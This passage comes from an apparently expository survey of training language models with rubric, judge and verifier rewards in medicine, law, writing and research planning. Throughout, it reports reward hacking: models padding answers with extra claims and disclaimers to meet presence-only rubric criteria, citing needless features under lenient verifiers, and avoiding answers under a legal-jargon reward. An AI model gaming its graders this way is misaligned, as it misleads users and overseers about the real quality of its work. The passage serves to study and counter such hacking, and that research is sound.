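If the model typically gives a token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5 = −0.22. A gap closer to zero means the model writes without the rubric much as it would with it, and in this sense it has internalized the criteria.

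In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and was closest to zero within 100 steps of that reward's peak. Under the weak judge, both reversed midway through training, but the weak judge's own reward kept rising until the end or nearly the end, so it gave no sign that training should stop.

The same measurements show that training fell far short of its goal, which was to teach the model to anticipate a rubric's criteria from the question. The untrained model earned 0.75 from the panel when it could read the medical rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't, so it could already satisfy most criteria when it was shown them. The best checkpoint trained with the weak judge earned only 0.38 without the rubric.

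### An accurate judge and an incomplete rubric

A better judge removes most of the wrongly credited criteria, but the rubric may still leave out things that matter. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses to the same questions from the model before training and at the end of the strong-judge medical run. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

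The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, while less than 9% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer could be wrong, rambling or misleading.

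Under such a rubric, adding material usually raises the expected score. Suppose an extra sentence has a 30% chance of meeting a criterion worth 3 points and a 10% chance of introducing a fault worth −4. On average it gains 0.9 points and loses 0.4, for a net gain of 0.5. If the rubric doesn't mention the fault, the average gain is 0.9.

The trained model's responses accordingly grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The model met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, with the largest increase in safety disclaimers. Its score on the absence criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. When responses to a prompt met more of the presence criteria, they also tended to contain more factual claims and more false ones. The share of false claims hardly changed, so the additional mistakes came mostly from making more claims.

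These are correlations, and the researchers did not test the explanation by retraining the model on rubrics with more penalties. The panel's instructions may also have widened the gap. When the panel scored without the rubric, it was told to rate conciseness separately and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. No person compared the responses. On separate data, the panel members' marks agreed fairly well with medical and science experts' marks (a macro-F1 of about 0.8), but that test covered individual criteria, not overall quality.

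The size of the effect also depends on the questions. When the same trained model answered HealthBench questions, the panel's overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points, from 4.64 to 4.41. The decline may have been smaller because the model padded these answers less. They grew by 70%, while its answers to the medical test prompts nearly tripled. The additional penalties in HealthBench's rubrics can't explain the difference, because the panel did not see those rubrics and the model had not trained on them.

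### Stronger judges, penalties and essential criteria

A stronger judge helps with both problems. In medicine, it cut the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 (as rated by GPT-5.4 alone), and in science from 1.65 to 0.31. But even in the best case, the science run with the stronger judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons against its untrained version when the judges had no rubric.

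Better judges are also expensive to run on millions of attempts. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Rubric Dropout* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, and they could afford it only for occasional checks.

When a criterion has a definite correct value, a program can do part of the judge's work. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to questions about images. If a criterion asks for the time shown on a clock, a language model extracts the time stated in the response, and a program compares it with the correct time. The language model is not given the correct time, so it cannot copy it by mistake. A judge model handles only the criteria that need interpretation. It is not given the image, because it might then work out the answer itself and credit a response that never stated it.

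Yu and colleagues also give a response zero reward if it fails any criterion marked as essential, so that minor virtues can't make up for a serious failure. In the fever example, an answer that forgot to recommend urgent care would receive no reward, even if it explained thermometers well. Averaged over 15 tests of image understanding, their method beat ordinary RLVR by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data, and their audits found fewer false positives for a model to exploit. The method suits tasks that are partly checkable, but criteria such as "explains the risk clearly" still depend on a judge.

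More penalties would counter padding directly, and other researchers have tried adding the same criteria for known faults to every rubric. These criteria can't cover faults that nobody has anticipated, and a penalty works only if the judge can detect the fault. A judge can mark "mentions dehydration" just by reading the response, but needs medical knowledge to mark "contains no false medical claims".

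### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric applies the same criteria to the model's answers thousands of times. Many rubrics also reuse generic criteria, such as "well organized", across prompts. If opening an answer with a bulleted summary satisfies that criterion, the model can earn the points on every question that uses it, whatever the answer contains.

Yang and colleagues address this by ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick is always rewarded. All attempts at the same prompt must be scored on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares them with one another. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria express the same demand and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. The team therefore tested removing similar criteria together, which worked better.

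They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade its answers to difficult HealthBench questions. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weak judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's scores with and without dropout, including a similar experiment in science:

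| | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late in training | Science, peak | Science, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric at every step | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout raised the late scores by 2 and 7 points but barely changed the peaks. Stopping at the peak without dropout would have given a better model than continuing to train with dropout, especially in science, where the score still fell a long way. Dropout is therefore mainly useful to developers who can't tell when to stop. They could use the self-internalization gap to decide, at least in the settings where Mahmoud and colleagues tested it. In medicine with the weak judge, stopping where the gap was smallest gave a panel reward within 0.13% of the best for all three model sizes.

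Other projects rewrite the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects and repairs them before training begins. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's errors during training to revise criteria and change their weights, while keeping the rubric's original requirements. This addresses a weakness of rubrics written in advance, whose writers have to guess which faults the model will develop.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, add criteria one at a time. They had found, in training on short fiction, that a model trained on a single criterion kept improving on that criterion, while the overall quality of its stories peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. Their method therefore moves on before the decline:

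1. Training starts with one criterion.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair of attempts at a prompt and picks the better one by that criterion. An attempt's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.
3. After a fixed number of steps, a new criterion joins and takes half of the total weight. The earlier ones share the other half equally, so with four criteria the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

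The model can judge its own attempts without a stronger judge, because it is better at recognizing a good response than at producing one. Comparisons also still distinguish between attempts when all of them are good, whereas absolute scores would cluster near the maximum. However, comparing every pair requires many judgments. Eight attempts form 28 pairs, so with 13 criteria a single prompt takes 364 comparisons.

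On HealthBench, this method improved a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the standard Rubrics as Rewards method and 13.5% for rubrics written for each question. On the subset that uses only the consensus criteria, the gains were 25.4%, 7.5% and 10.5%, respectively. Adding criteria gradually but scoring each attempt on its own still gave gains of 13.4% and 23.9%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the curriculum. In fiction, training with this method continued to help for more than 1,000 steps, while training with static rubrics stalled after a few hundred. Human annotators preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time.

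These are the best results so far for keeping rubric training productive, but the health results leave the problem of incomplete rubrics unresolved. Motwani and colleagues built their 13 general criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics and then measured success on HealthBench. They did not ask judges without a rubric whether the health advice had improved, which is the test that the Scale AI model failed. People's preference for the stories is better evidence of real improvement, but for a different task.

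### Measuring exploitation exactly

All these studies estimate true quality with a stronger judge or a panel of people, and either can be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the true reward. A small set of rules decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action, based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and the destination of the data. The model must explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features matter in each one.

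The true reward is an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of relevant features that the explanation cites. Suppose three features caused a decision. An explanation that cites only those three scores 1 on both. If it also cites five others, recall is still 1, but precision drops to 3/8 and F1 to 0.55. A verifier that measures only recall would give both explanations full marks, much as a rubric made up of presence criteria would.

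Arunkumar and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models on the true reward and on seven flawed versions of it. The model started with a true score of 0.73:

| Verifier used in training | Verifier's own score at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Same as the true score | 0.87 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Measures only recall | 0.97 | 0.69 |

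The model learned to pad its explanations under both flawed verifiers in the table. In the run that checked whether the cited features were sufficient, it came to cite about eight features per explanation without using more words, so a length limit would not have prevented this padding. The result supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation for the longer medical answers, because the reward's only flaw here was that it did not penalize superfluous content.

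A judge model did no measurable harm in the same experiment. When Claude Haiku identified the features that an explanation cited, the true score ended at 0.865, matching the score from exact training. But identifying cited features is much easier than grading medical advice, and this result comes from a single run.

Before training, the researchers could predict which verifiers would cause trouble. They gave each verifier pairs of explanations whose true scores they knew, then measured how often it scored the worse one higher and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. The verifier that checked for sufficiency scored the worse explanation higher 21% of the time. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low, because the model can learn to exploit inflated scores, whereas low scores mostly fail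 to reward good attempts.

A second implementation partly confirmed this. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true score in all ten further runs, though the drop was clear in only seven. The drops ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and five attempts to explain the difference failed. A developer can therefore use the test to predict the direction of the harm but not its size.

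The findings on rubrics favor strict judges and rewards that penalize unsupported or irrelevant content. But excessive strictness can make rewards too rare to learn from, as happened in *NOVER*. Testing a rubric in advance is also harder than testing a set of access rules, because no program can calculate the true quality of medical advice. The practical alternative is to test the rubric against a held-out set of expert grades, like the one Bansal and colleagues used, although accuracy on such a set does not guarantee reliable grading during training.

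## Law and writing, where experts disagree about quality

Testing a rubric against expert grades works well only if different experts would give similar grades. In law and writing they often disagree, although a program can check parts of both:

| | A program can check | A program cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Whether a cited case exists, whether a quotation matches the judgment, when an appeal is due, exam answers | How strong an argument is, how risky a clause is, whether a client should settle |
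| Writing | Length, format, required phrases, names, dates and figures | Voice, interest, originality |

Automatic checks can mislead even where they are possible. A genuine quotation may come from a dissenting opinion, which is not binding law, and a deadline may depend on the day a letter legally counts as delivered. A search can find copied sentences in a story, but not an unoriginal plot retold in different words.

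### Training on court decisions and exam questions

Many attempts to train legal reasoning with verifiable rewards use Chinese law. In a common task, the model reads the facts of a criminal case and predicts the outcome, with the court's decision as the reference answer. *LegalEvolver* (2026) rewards a model for predicting the right articles of law, charges and prison term. Its reinforcement learning stage used only 1,448 cases, all of which were still hard for the model after several attempts. Without that stage, the average score was 58.5 instead of 61.5.

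As with other reference answers, a model can lose reward for reasoning better than the court did. The method also covers only disputes that reached a decision, and most contracts never end up in court.

*LegalOne* (2026) also trains on multiple-choice questions generated from legal documents. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) adds a judge model to its answer matching to grade the reasoning as well as the answer. The judge checks whether the reasoning reaches its conclusion by applying a legal rule to the facts, and whether it follows citation standards. *LegalΔ* (2025) adds a reward for how much the reasoning contributes beyond a direct answer.

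*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes translating statutes into formal code, so that a proof kernel like Lean's can supply the reward. This suits rules such as "a household qualifies if its income is below $30,000". But many laws depend on whether someone acted reasonably, which a kernel cannot decide. A mistranslated statute could also pass the kernel's check, just as a mistranslated theorem can, although *Closing the Loop* describes the kernel's signal as perfect.

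Rewarding text for looking like legal writing is much easier, and much worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an experiment that did this deliberately, training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the reward

1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

The reward measures each feature in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, capped at 3. A response full of invented cases could therefore earn 3 of the 6 possible points from its citations alone. The paper calls the resulting reward hacking "strategic abstention", meaning the model avoids answering.

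Reward models can cover more of what lawyers value. *LexReward* (2026) trains separate reward models for style, for legal elements such as facts and statutes, and for the chain of reasoning. Each reward model improved the trained model on the dimension it scored, without reference answers. But *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a human-verified test based mainly on Chinese law, finds that existing specialized reward models are less reliable on legal tasks than strong general-purpose models.

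### How far legal and financial experts agree

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 questions based on their work in law and finance. Each question has 10 to 30 weighted criteria, which a second expert reviewed. Independent experts then accepted 93.9% of the criteria, so the professionals largely agreed on what a good answer should contain.

The experts agreed less on whether a given answer met a criterion. Two experts graded responses to each of 101 questions, and Cohen's kappa between them was 0.589 for law and finance together. If the responses met half of the criteria, the two experts would have agreed on about 79% of their judgments (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.589). In Su and colleagues' study of exam questions, kappa between people and large models was about 0.83. The PRBench criteria are yes-or-no statements that most readers should be able to apply,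 so experts would probably disagree more about the overall strength of an argument.

The best judge models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.605 for GPT-4.1. A cheap model can therefore stand in for one expert. But a model rewarded according to a single expert's grades partly learns that expert's opinions, and nobody can tell from those grades whether a judge has become better than the expert.

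### Results on professional legal tests

Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. In each task, an AI agent receives an instruction and a client's files and must produce a piece of legal work (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*). A task counts as completed only if the work meets every criterion in its rubric.

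Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, tested leading models that month. The testing company Vals AI ran an updated version on 44 models in November, published as Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). The table gives a selection:

| Model | Tasks completed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | May 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.4% | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1% | May 2026 |
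| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.8% | May 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | November 2026 |
| Muse Ember | 25.0% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.2% | November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | November 2026 |

Some of the rise may come from changes to the test. Before the November run, Harvey removed 17 criteria that were impossible to meet, and Vals AI improved the software that runs the agents.

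The all-or-nothing rule also makes the work look worse than it is. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria but completed only 27% of the tasks. One of Harvey's test sets has about 10,000 criteria for 180 tasks, or about 56 per task. A model that missed criteria at the same rate, but at random, would complete 0.963⁵⁶, or 12%, of tasks with 56 criteria each. Gemini completed more than that, so its misses were probably concentrated in certain tasks. Grading errors can also lower the completion rate, since a judge that wrongly rejected 1% of satisfied criteria would fail 43% of flawless submissions.

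These LAB results include no scores for lawyers, but in October 2025 Vals AI compared AI products with lawyers on legal research questions. The products scored 74–78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. Relevant and valid citations counted for 40% of the score.

Models also do well when each question has a short, known answer. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 leads with 88.6%, and the top 16 models are within 2.4 points of one another. Open-ended questions are harder. Akyürek and colleagues tested 20 models in late 2025, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led. The best score was 50% across all the legal questions and 37% on the hard subset. That subset is the half of the legal questions on which models did worst, so its low scores are partly the result of selection.

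Harvey has also used expert rubrics as rewards. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* reports that reinforcement learning on the open-weight model GLM-5.1 raised the share of LAB criteria met from 85.3% to 91.3%, and the share of tasks completed from 5.9% to 12.6%. Harvey traced much of the gain to three changes in the model's behavior. The model newly met 243 criteria by using exact figures instead of rounded ones, 185 by always producing the requested document, and 70 by staying faithful to the source files. These improvements are mostly matters of diligence, and a program could check many of them, though Harvey sees real legal competence in them.

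A later project trained Kimi K3 on about 1,750 tasks with expert rubrics, using another Kimi model as the judge. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* reports that the share of LAB tasks completed rose by 9 percentage points. The model also improved on unseen agent benchmarks from two other companies. But its score on PRBench's hard legal questions rose only from 36.0% to 36.8%, which was not statistically significant.

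Law therefore still lags, but only in some kinds of work. The lag has largely disappeared for questions with short answers. It is shrinking for work with client files, where paying experts to write tasks and rubrics produced clear gains, so a lack of investment explains that lag better than a lack of verifiers. A lack of verifiers is a more plausible explanation for the lag in open-ended advice, because even experts who share a list of criteria often grade the same answer differently. There is less evidence about advice, however, because Harvey's training tasks resembled LAB and not PRBench, so more training on advice itself might help.

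### Choosing between two pieces of writing

Agreement seems to be even lower in writing. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed with one another on about 73% of pairs of summaries. If both choices are equally common, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, or 0.46. Two stories may differ only in matters of taste, whereas summaries can also differ in accuracy and completeness.

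Readers usually find it easier to pick the better of two stories than to say whether one deserves a 7 or an 8. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, built a training method on such comparisons at Alibaba:

1. The model writes a group of texts, for example 16, for one prompt.
2. The training program picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. A judge model compares each text with the reference. It writes criteria that suit the pair, criticizes both texts and gives each a score from 0 to 10.
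4. A text that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and the others get −1.
5. If 13 or more of the 16 comparisons go the same way, the program discards the prompt, because the reference was probably unusually good or bad.

Comparing every pair would take 120 judgments instead of about 16. The reference also improves as the model does, so it never becomes too easy to beat.

Jia and colleagues trained the judge on about 10,000 pairs of texts that people had ranked. Judge models can favor a text because of its position, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the first text higher about 60% of the time. To counter this, the researchers presented the training pairs in both orders.

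The judge was still a poor predictor of human taste. It chose the same text as people in 57.5% of creative-writing pairs and 54.8% of everyday pairs, such as social media posts. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. A conventional reward model, which scores each text separately, matched people's choices more often, in 64.7% and 62.8% of pairs. On a general test of reward models, the judge scored 87.4% and the conventional model scored 92.9%.

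Even so, the less accurate pairwise judge was better for training. The starting model scored 1.23 on the team's own writing test. It scored 3.84 after training with the pairwise judge, but only 2.83 after training with the conventional reward model, which led it to produce some gibberish. Yet the model trained with the conventional reward model had the highest score of all on WritingBench, a public benchmark, so a high score there does not establish that a model writes well. It scored 8.87 out of 10, compared with 8.29 for the model trained with the pairwise judge.

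Texts produced under the conventional reward model were also 45% longer than those produced under the pairwise judge. About 22% of their length was explanation of how well they met the request, compared with 4% under the pairwise judge.

Human comparisons gave more modest results. People compared a second model, Writing-R1, with the model it was trained from on 166 prompts. They preferred Writing-R1 on 47, the original on 13, and neither on 106. Against a version trained with the conventional reward model, Writing-R1 won 28 comparisons and lost 18, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

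### Combining taste with checkable instructions

A writer also has to follow instructions. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who wants to answer a patient's thank-you letter and specifies the exact first and last sentences. A program could check those sentences, but not whether the reply sounds warm.

The team, mostly at Tencent, trained a reward model on 200,000 pairs of texts that people had ranked. Unlike the judge in *Writing-Zero*, it scores each text separately during training. A second model checks whether the text meets every stated requirement. If it does not, the program subtracts a penalty

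δ = (n · r + n · γ − total of all scores) ÷ (n − k)

where n is the number of texts in the group, k is the number that break a requirement, r is the highest score among those, and γ is a safety margin. Suppose three slogans score 7, 8 and 4, and the one with 8 exceeds the word limit. With a margin of 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) ÷ 2 = 4. The scores become 7, 4 and 4, with a mean of 5, so training reinforces only the first slogan. The penalty always pushes rule-breaking texts below the group's average, however well written they are.

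Liao and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards. In the table, "writing wins" is how often a judge model preferred Qwen's text to the answer human experts had chosen as the best from six leading models. The other two columns measure how well Qwen followed instructions.

| Reward | Writing wins | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
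| Writing quality only | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Checkable requirements only | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Simple average of both | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

Training on the checkable requirements alone made the writing worse. When the model was trained only on writing quality, it became worse at following instructions, partly because its texts grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average and broke length limits. RLMR avoided both problems, but its texts still lost to the chosen answers in nearly nine of ten comparisons.

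The human results are harder to interpret. In comparisons on 200 prompts, people preferred RLMR's text to the quality-only model's 45.5% of the time and to the simple-average model's 33.5% of the time. The rest were ties or losses. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, returned to comparing texts in pairs and made the reasons for each choice explicit. The judge first lists how the two texts differ, then writes weighted criteria for those differences and scores each from −2 to +2. Suppose one wedding speech has a better story than the other (weight 3, score +2) but is slightly too long (weight 2, score −1). Its overall score is (3 × 2 − 2 × 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8. Programs can add or subtract points for checkable requirements such as word count. The judge follows a general guide to writing criteria, which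 the team improved by testing changes against about 2,000 human-ranked pairs.

This system agreed with known preferences an average of 89.4% of the time across four benchmarks, compared with 84.3% for the best conventional reward model. A model trained with it through reinforcement learning averaged 71.3 on five public tests, compared with 68.4 for one trained with a conventional reward model. But those tests cover skills such as following instructions, answering factual questions and understanding emotions. The team saw richer expression and clearer opinions in the model's writing, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than a blind comparison.

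None of these rewards favors variety across a model's outputs. If a judge slightly prefers stories with hopeful endings, training can make every story end that way, even though each one wins its own comparison. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that models repeat themselves on open-ended requests and that different models often give strikingly similar answers. They also found that reward models and judge models match human ratings less well when people's preferences differ.

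### Blind tests against professional writers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, compared AI with writers trained in graduate creative-writing programs. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors, and readers chose between them without knowing who had written which.

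When ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini worked from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for the AI's writing quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference. Ordinary readers had mixed opinions. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author. Fine-tuning removed habits such as frequent clichés, and experts then preferred the AI's writing, with an odds ratio of 1.87.

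This fine-tuning trained the models to imitate examples, so it needed no verifier. The models' weakness in short passages therefore came from how developers had trained them, and it was cheap to correct. The test did not cover whether a model can sustain a novel or develop its own style.

At a meeting with developers in January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of GPT-5.2's writing, "I think we just screwed that up." He explained that OpenAI had limited capacity and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. He hoped that later versions would write better than GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025.

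The lack of a verifier could explain why writing improved slowly, but it is not enough to explain why a newer model wrote worse than an older one. In the RLMR experiment, training on checkable requirements alone reduced the quality of the prose, which suggests how such a decline can happen. A lack of investment is therefore the better explanation for the lag that readers saw in 2025 and early 2026. The two causes are connected, however, because developers can measure the gain from another month of work much more easily in coding than in prose.

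Verifiers matter more for surpassing good imitation. The *Rubric Curriculum RL* experiment described earlier shows that training with an imperfect judge can improve fiction. But its readers compared the stories with other AI writing, and the blind tests against professionals used models from 2025, so neither result shows how far the best models of late 2026 still lag behind skilled writers.

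## Research judgment and strategy, where results come late

Experts in law and writing may never agree on which work is better, but a research plan or business strategy eventually produces a result. The experiment works or fails, and the product sells or doesn't. But the result may come months after the choice, comes only once, and depends partly on luck. A company that launches one of three possible products also never learns how the other two would have sold.

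Suppose a model chooses products for a company, and each choice takes six months to show results. Training adjusts the model after each batch of results, so the model can be updated only twice a year. The DeepSeek run described earlier made 10,400 updates, which would take 5,200 years at this pace. Larger batches would help, but DeepSeek's run used more than five million graded attempts, and few companies make even 100 comparable choices a year.

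Luck makes each outcome less informative. If good choices succeed 60% of the time and mediocre ones 50%, it takes about 200 outcomes of each kind before the expected difference is twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. At 100 choices a year, the company would need four years to detect this difference. GRPO also compares several attempts at the same problem, while the company tries only one option for each decision.

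Machine-learning experiments are much faster, but still slow compared with running a test suite. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 experiments, most of them on very small models. They took 171,862 hours of computing on H100 chips, an average of about 65 hours each. Running one such experiment for each of DeepSeek's attempts would occupy 10,000 chips for nearly four years.

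### Choosing the next step in an investigation

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of small research decisions. The company looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour, gave several Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. Another Claude model, given how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

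Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This improvement looks fast compared with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that research taste improves slowly, though with 129 cases, each percentage has a standard error of about four points.

The selection of cases favors the models because the researcher's choice had room for improvement in every case. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview scored 64% on the first kind of moment and 20% on the second, researchers would have to make choices with room for improvement more than two thirds of the time for it to win half of all comparisons.

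The 20% figure suggests that the judge doesn't simply favor ideas from other Claude models. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to compare the known result of the researcher's step with a guess about what the alternative would have produced.

In a second experiment, the agents did carry out their own ideas. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety about how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

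The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and defined the score, so a program could quickly check whether an idea had worked. The agents also spent far more hours on the problem than the two researchers did, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The experiment is strong evidence that models can find good methods once someone has made a research problem gradable, but it doesn't test whether they can pick a problem worth solving.

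### Predicting the results of experiments

Finished experiments can supply graded questions without further waiting. A model reads about an experiment, predicts the result, and earns a reward if the prediction matches the record. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that leading models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing when asked which of two research ideas would score higher on a set of benchmarks.

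Training can improve models' predictions of which research ideas will succeed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) built pairs of ideas from public leaderboards in language processing. Small models trained on these pairs matched or outperformed leading general models. The paper suggests using such predictors as reward models for research agents, but has not yet tested how much they help in choosing ideas. Leaderboards also contain few ideas that failed before publication.

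Wang and colleagues tested a cheaper method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. They put records of past experiments into the prompt and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each new change would improve the results. They then measured the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the changes, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Across five research settings, past records from the same setting raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.77.

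Records of relevant experiments mattered more than the choice of model. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models ranked the changes better with the records than the strongest did without them. Raising one model's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at low effort improved it to 0.89. Some research judgment may therefore depend on experience that models haven't had. Such records are expensive to produce, however, and 2,653 of them would make a very small training set.

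The predictions also helped choose experiments. When the model could pick three of sixteen proposed changes, records from the same setting reduced the loss from missing the best one by 58% on average. But all the changes aimed to improve a fixed score, such as accuracy or speed, and someone still had to decide that the score was worth improving.

Citation counts and reviewers' preferences could extend the method to judging how important a question is. Millions of papers already have citation counts, so a program could grade a model's guess about which of two papers other researchers cited more. But citations take years to accumulate and depend on fashion, the size of the field and the authors' fame. A model trained on them would learn what attracts attention, which overlaps only partly with what turns out to be true or useful.

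### Rubrics for research plans

Supervisors criticize a student's plan before the student runs any experiments, and a rubric can do something similar. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained models at Meta to write research plans this way:

1. A language model reads a published paper and describes the problem its authors faced, without giving away their solution.
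2. The same model writes 15 criteria that a good plan must meet, and a second model keeps the best ten.
3. The model in training sees only the problem and writes a plan of at most 750 words.
4. A frozen copy of the original model marks each criterion. It gives credit only if the relevant part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws.
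5. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus a penalty if the plan is too long.

The machine-learning training set had 6,872 such problems, each from a different conference paper. In a test, 25 experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 problems. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and its average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. They also judged 84% of the criteria necessary for a good plan, so a model can apparently extract useful rubrics from papers.

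The experts found the trained model's plans sounder but also more complicated, and the model won only 36% of comparisons on feasibility. The likely cause is the grader, which was poor at detecting wasted effort. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising but began to diverge from those of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100.

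They also trained models on medical papers and on recent preprints from several sciences, and found relative gains of 12–22%. Three leading models graded those plans. Their grades on the machine-learning plans had agreed only weakly with the experts' (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.30), so the gains outside machine learning are less certain than the experts' 70%.

The experts thought the trained model's plans would lead to better results 73% of the time, but nobody carried out any of the plans, so this is itself a prediction about research. The criteria also come from the path one group of researchers took, so a plan with a better path could lose points.

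### Forecasting as practice for judgment

Forecasting avoids one of the main problems with training on decisions, because a forecast normally doesn't change the event it predicts. The outcome of one event can therefore be used to grade any number of forecasts. Questions about past events can also be used for training right away.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a Qwen model on 2,113 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The model could search the web, and filters removed material published after a cutoff date 7 to 90 days before the answer became known. With eight attempts at each question, training used about 16,900 graded attempts. Each attempt ended in a probability p and earned

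1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The squared term is the Brier score, for which lower is better. This reward favors honest probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance, answering 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while answering 0.9 earns 0.75.

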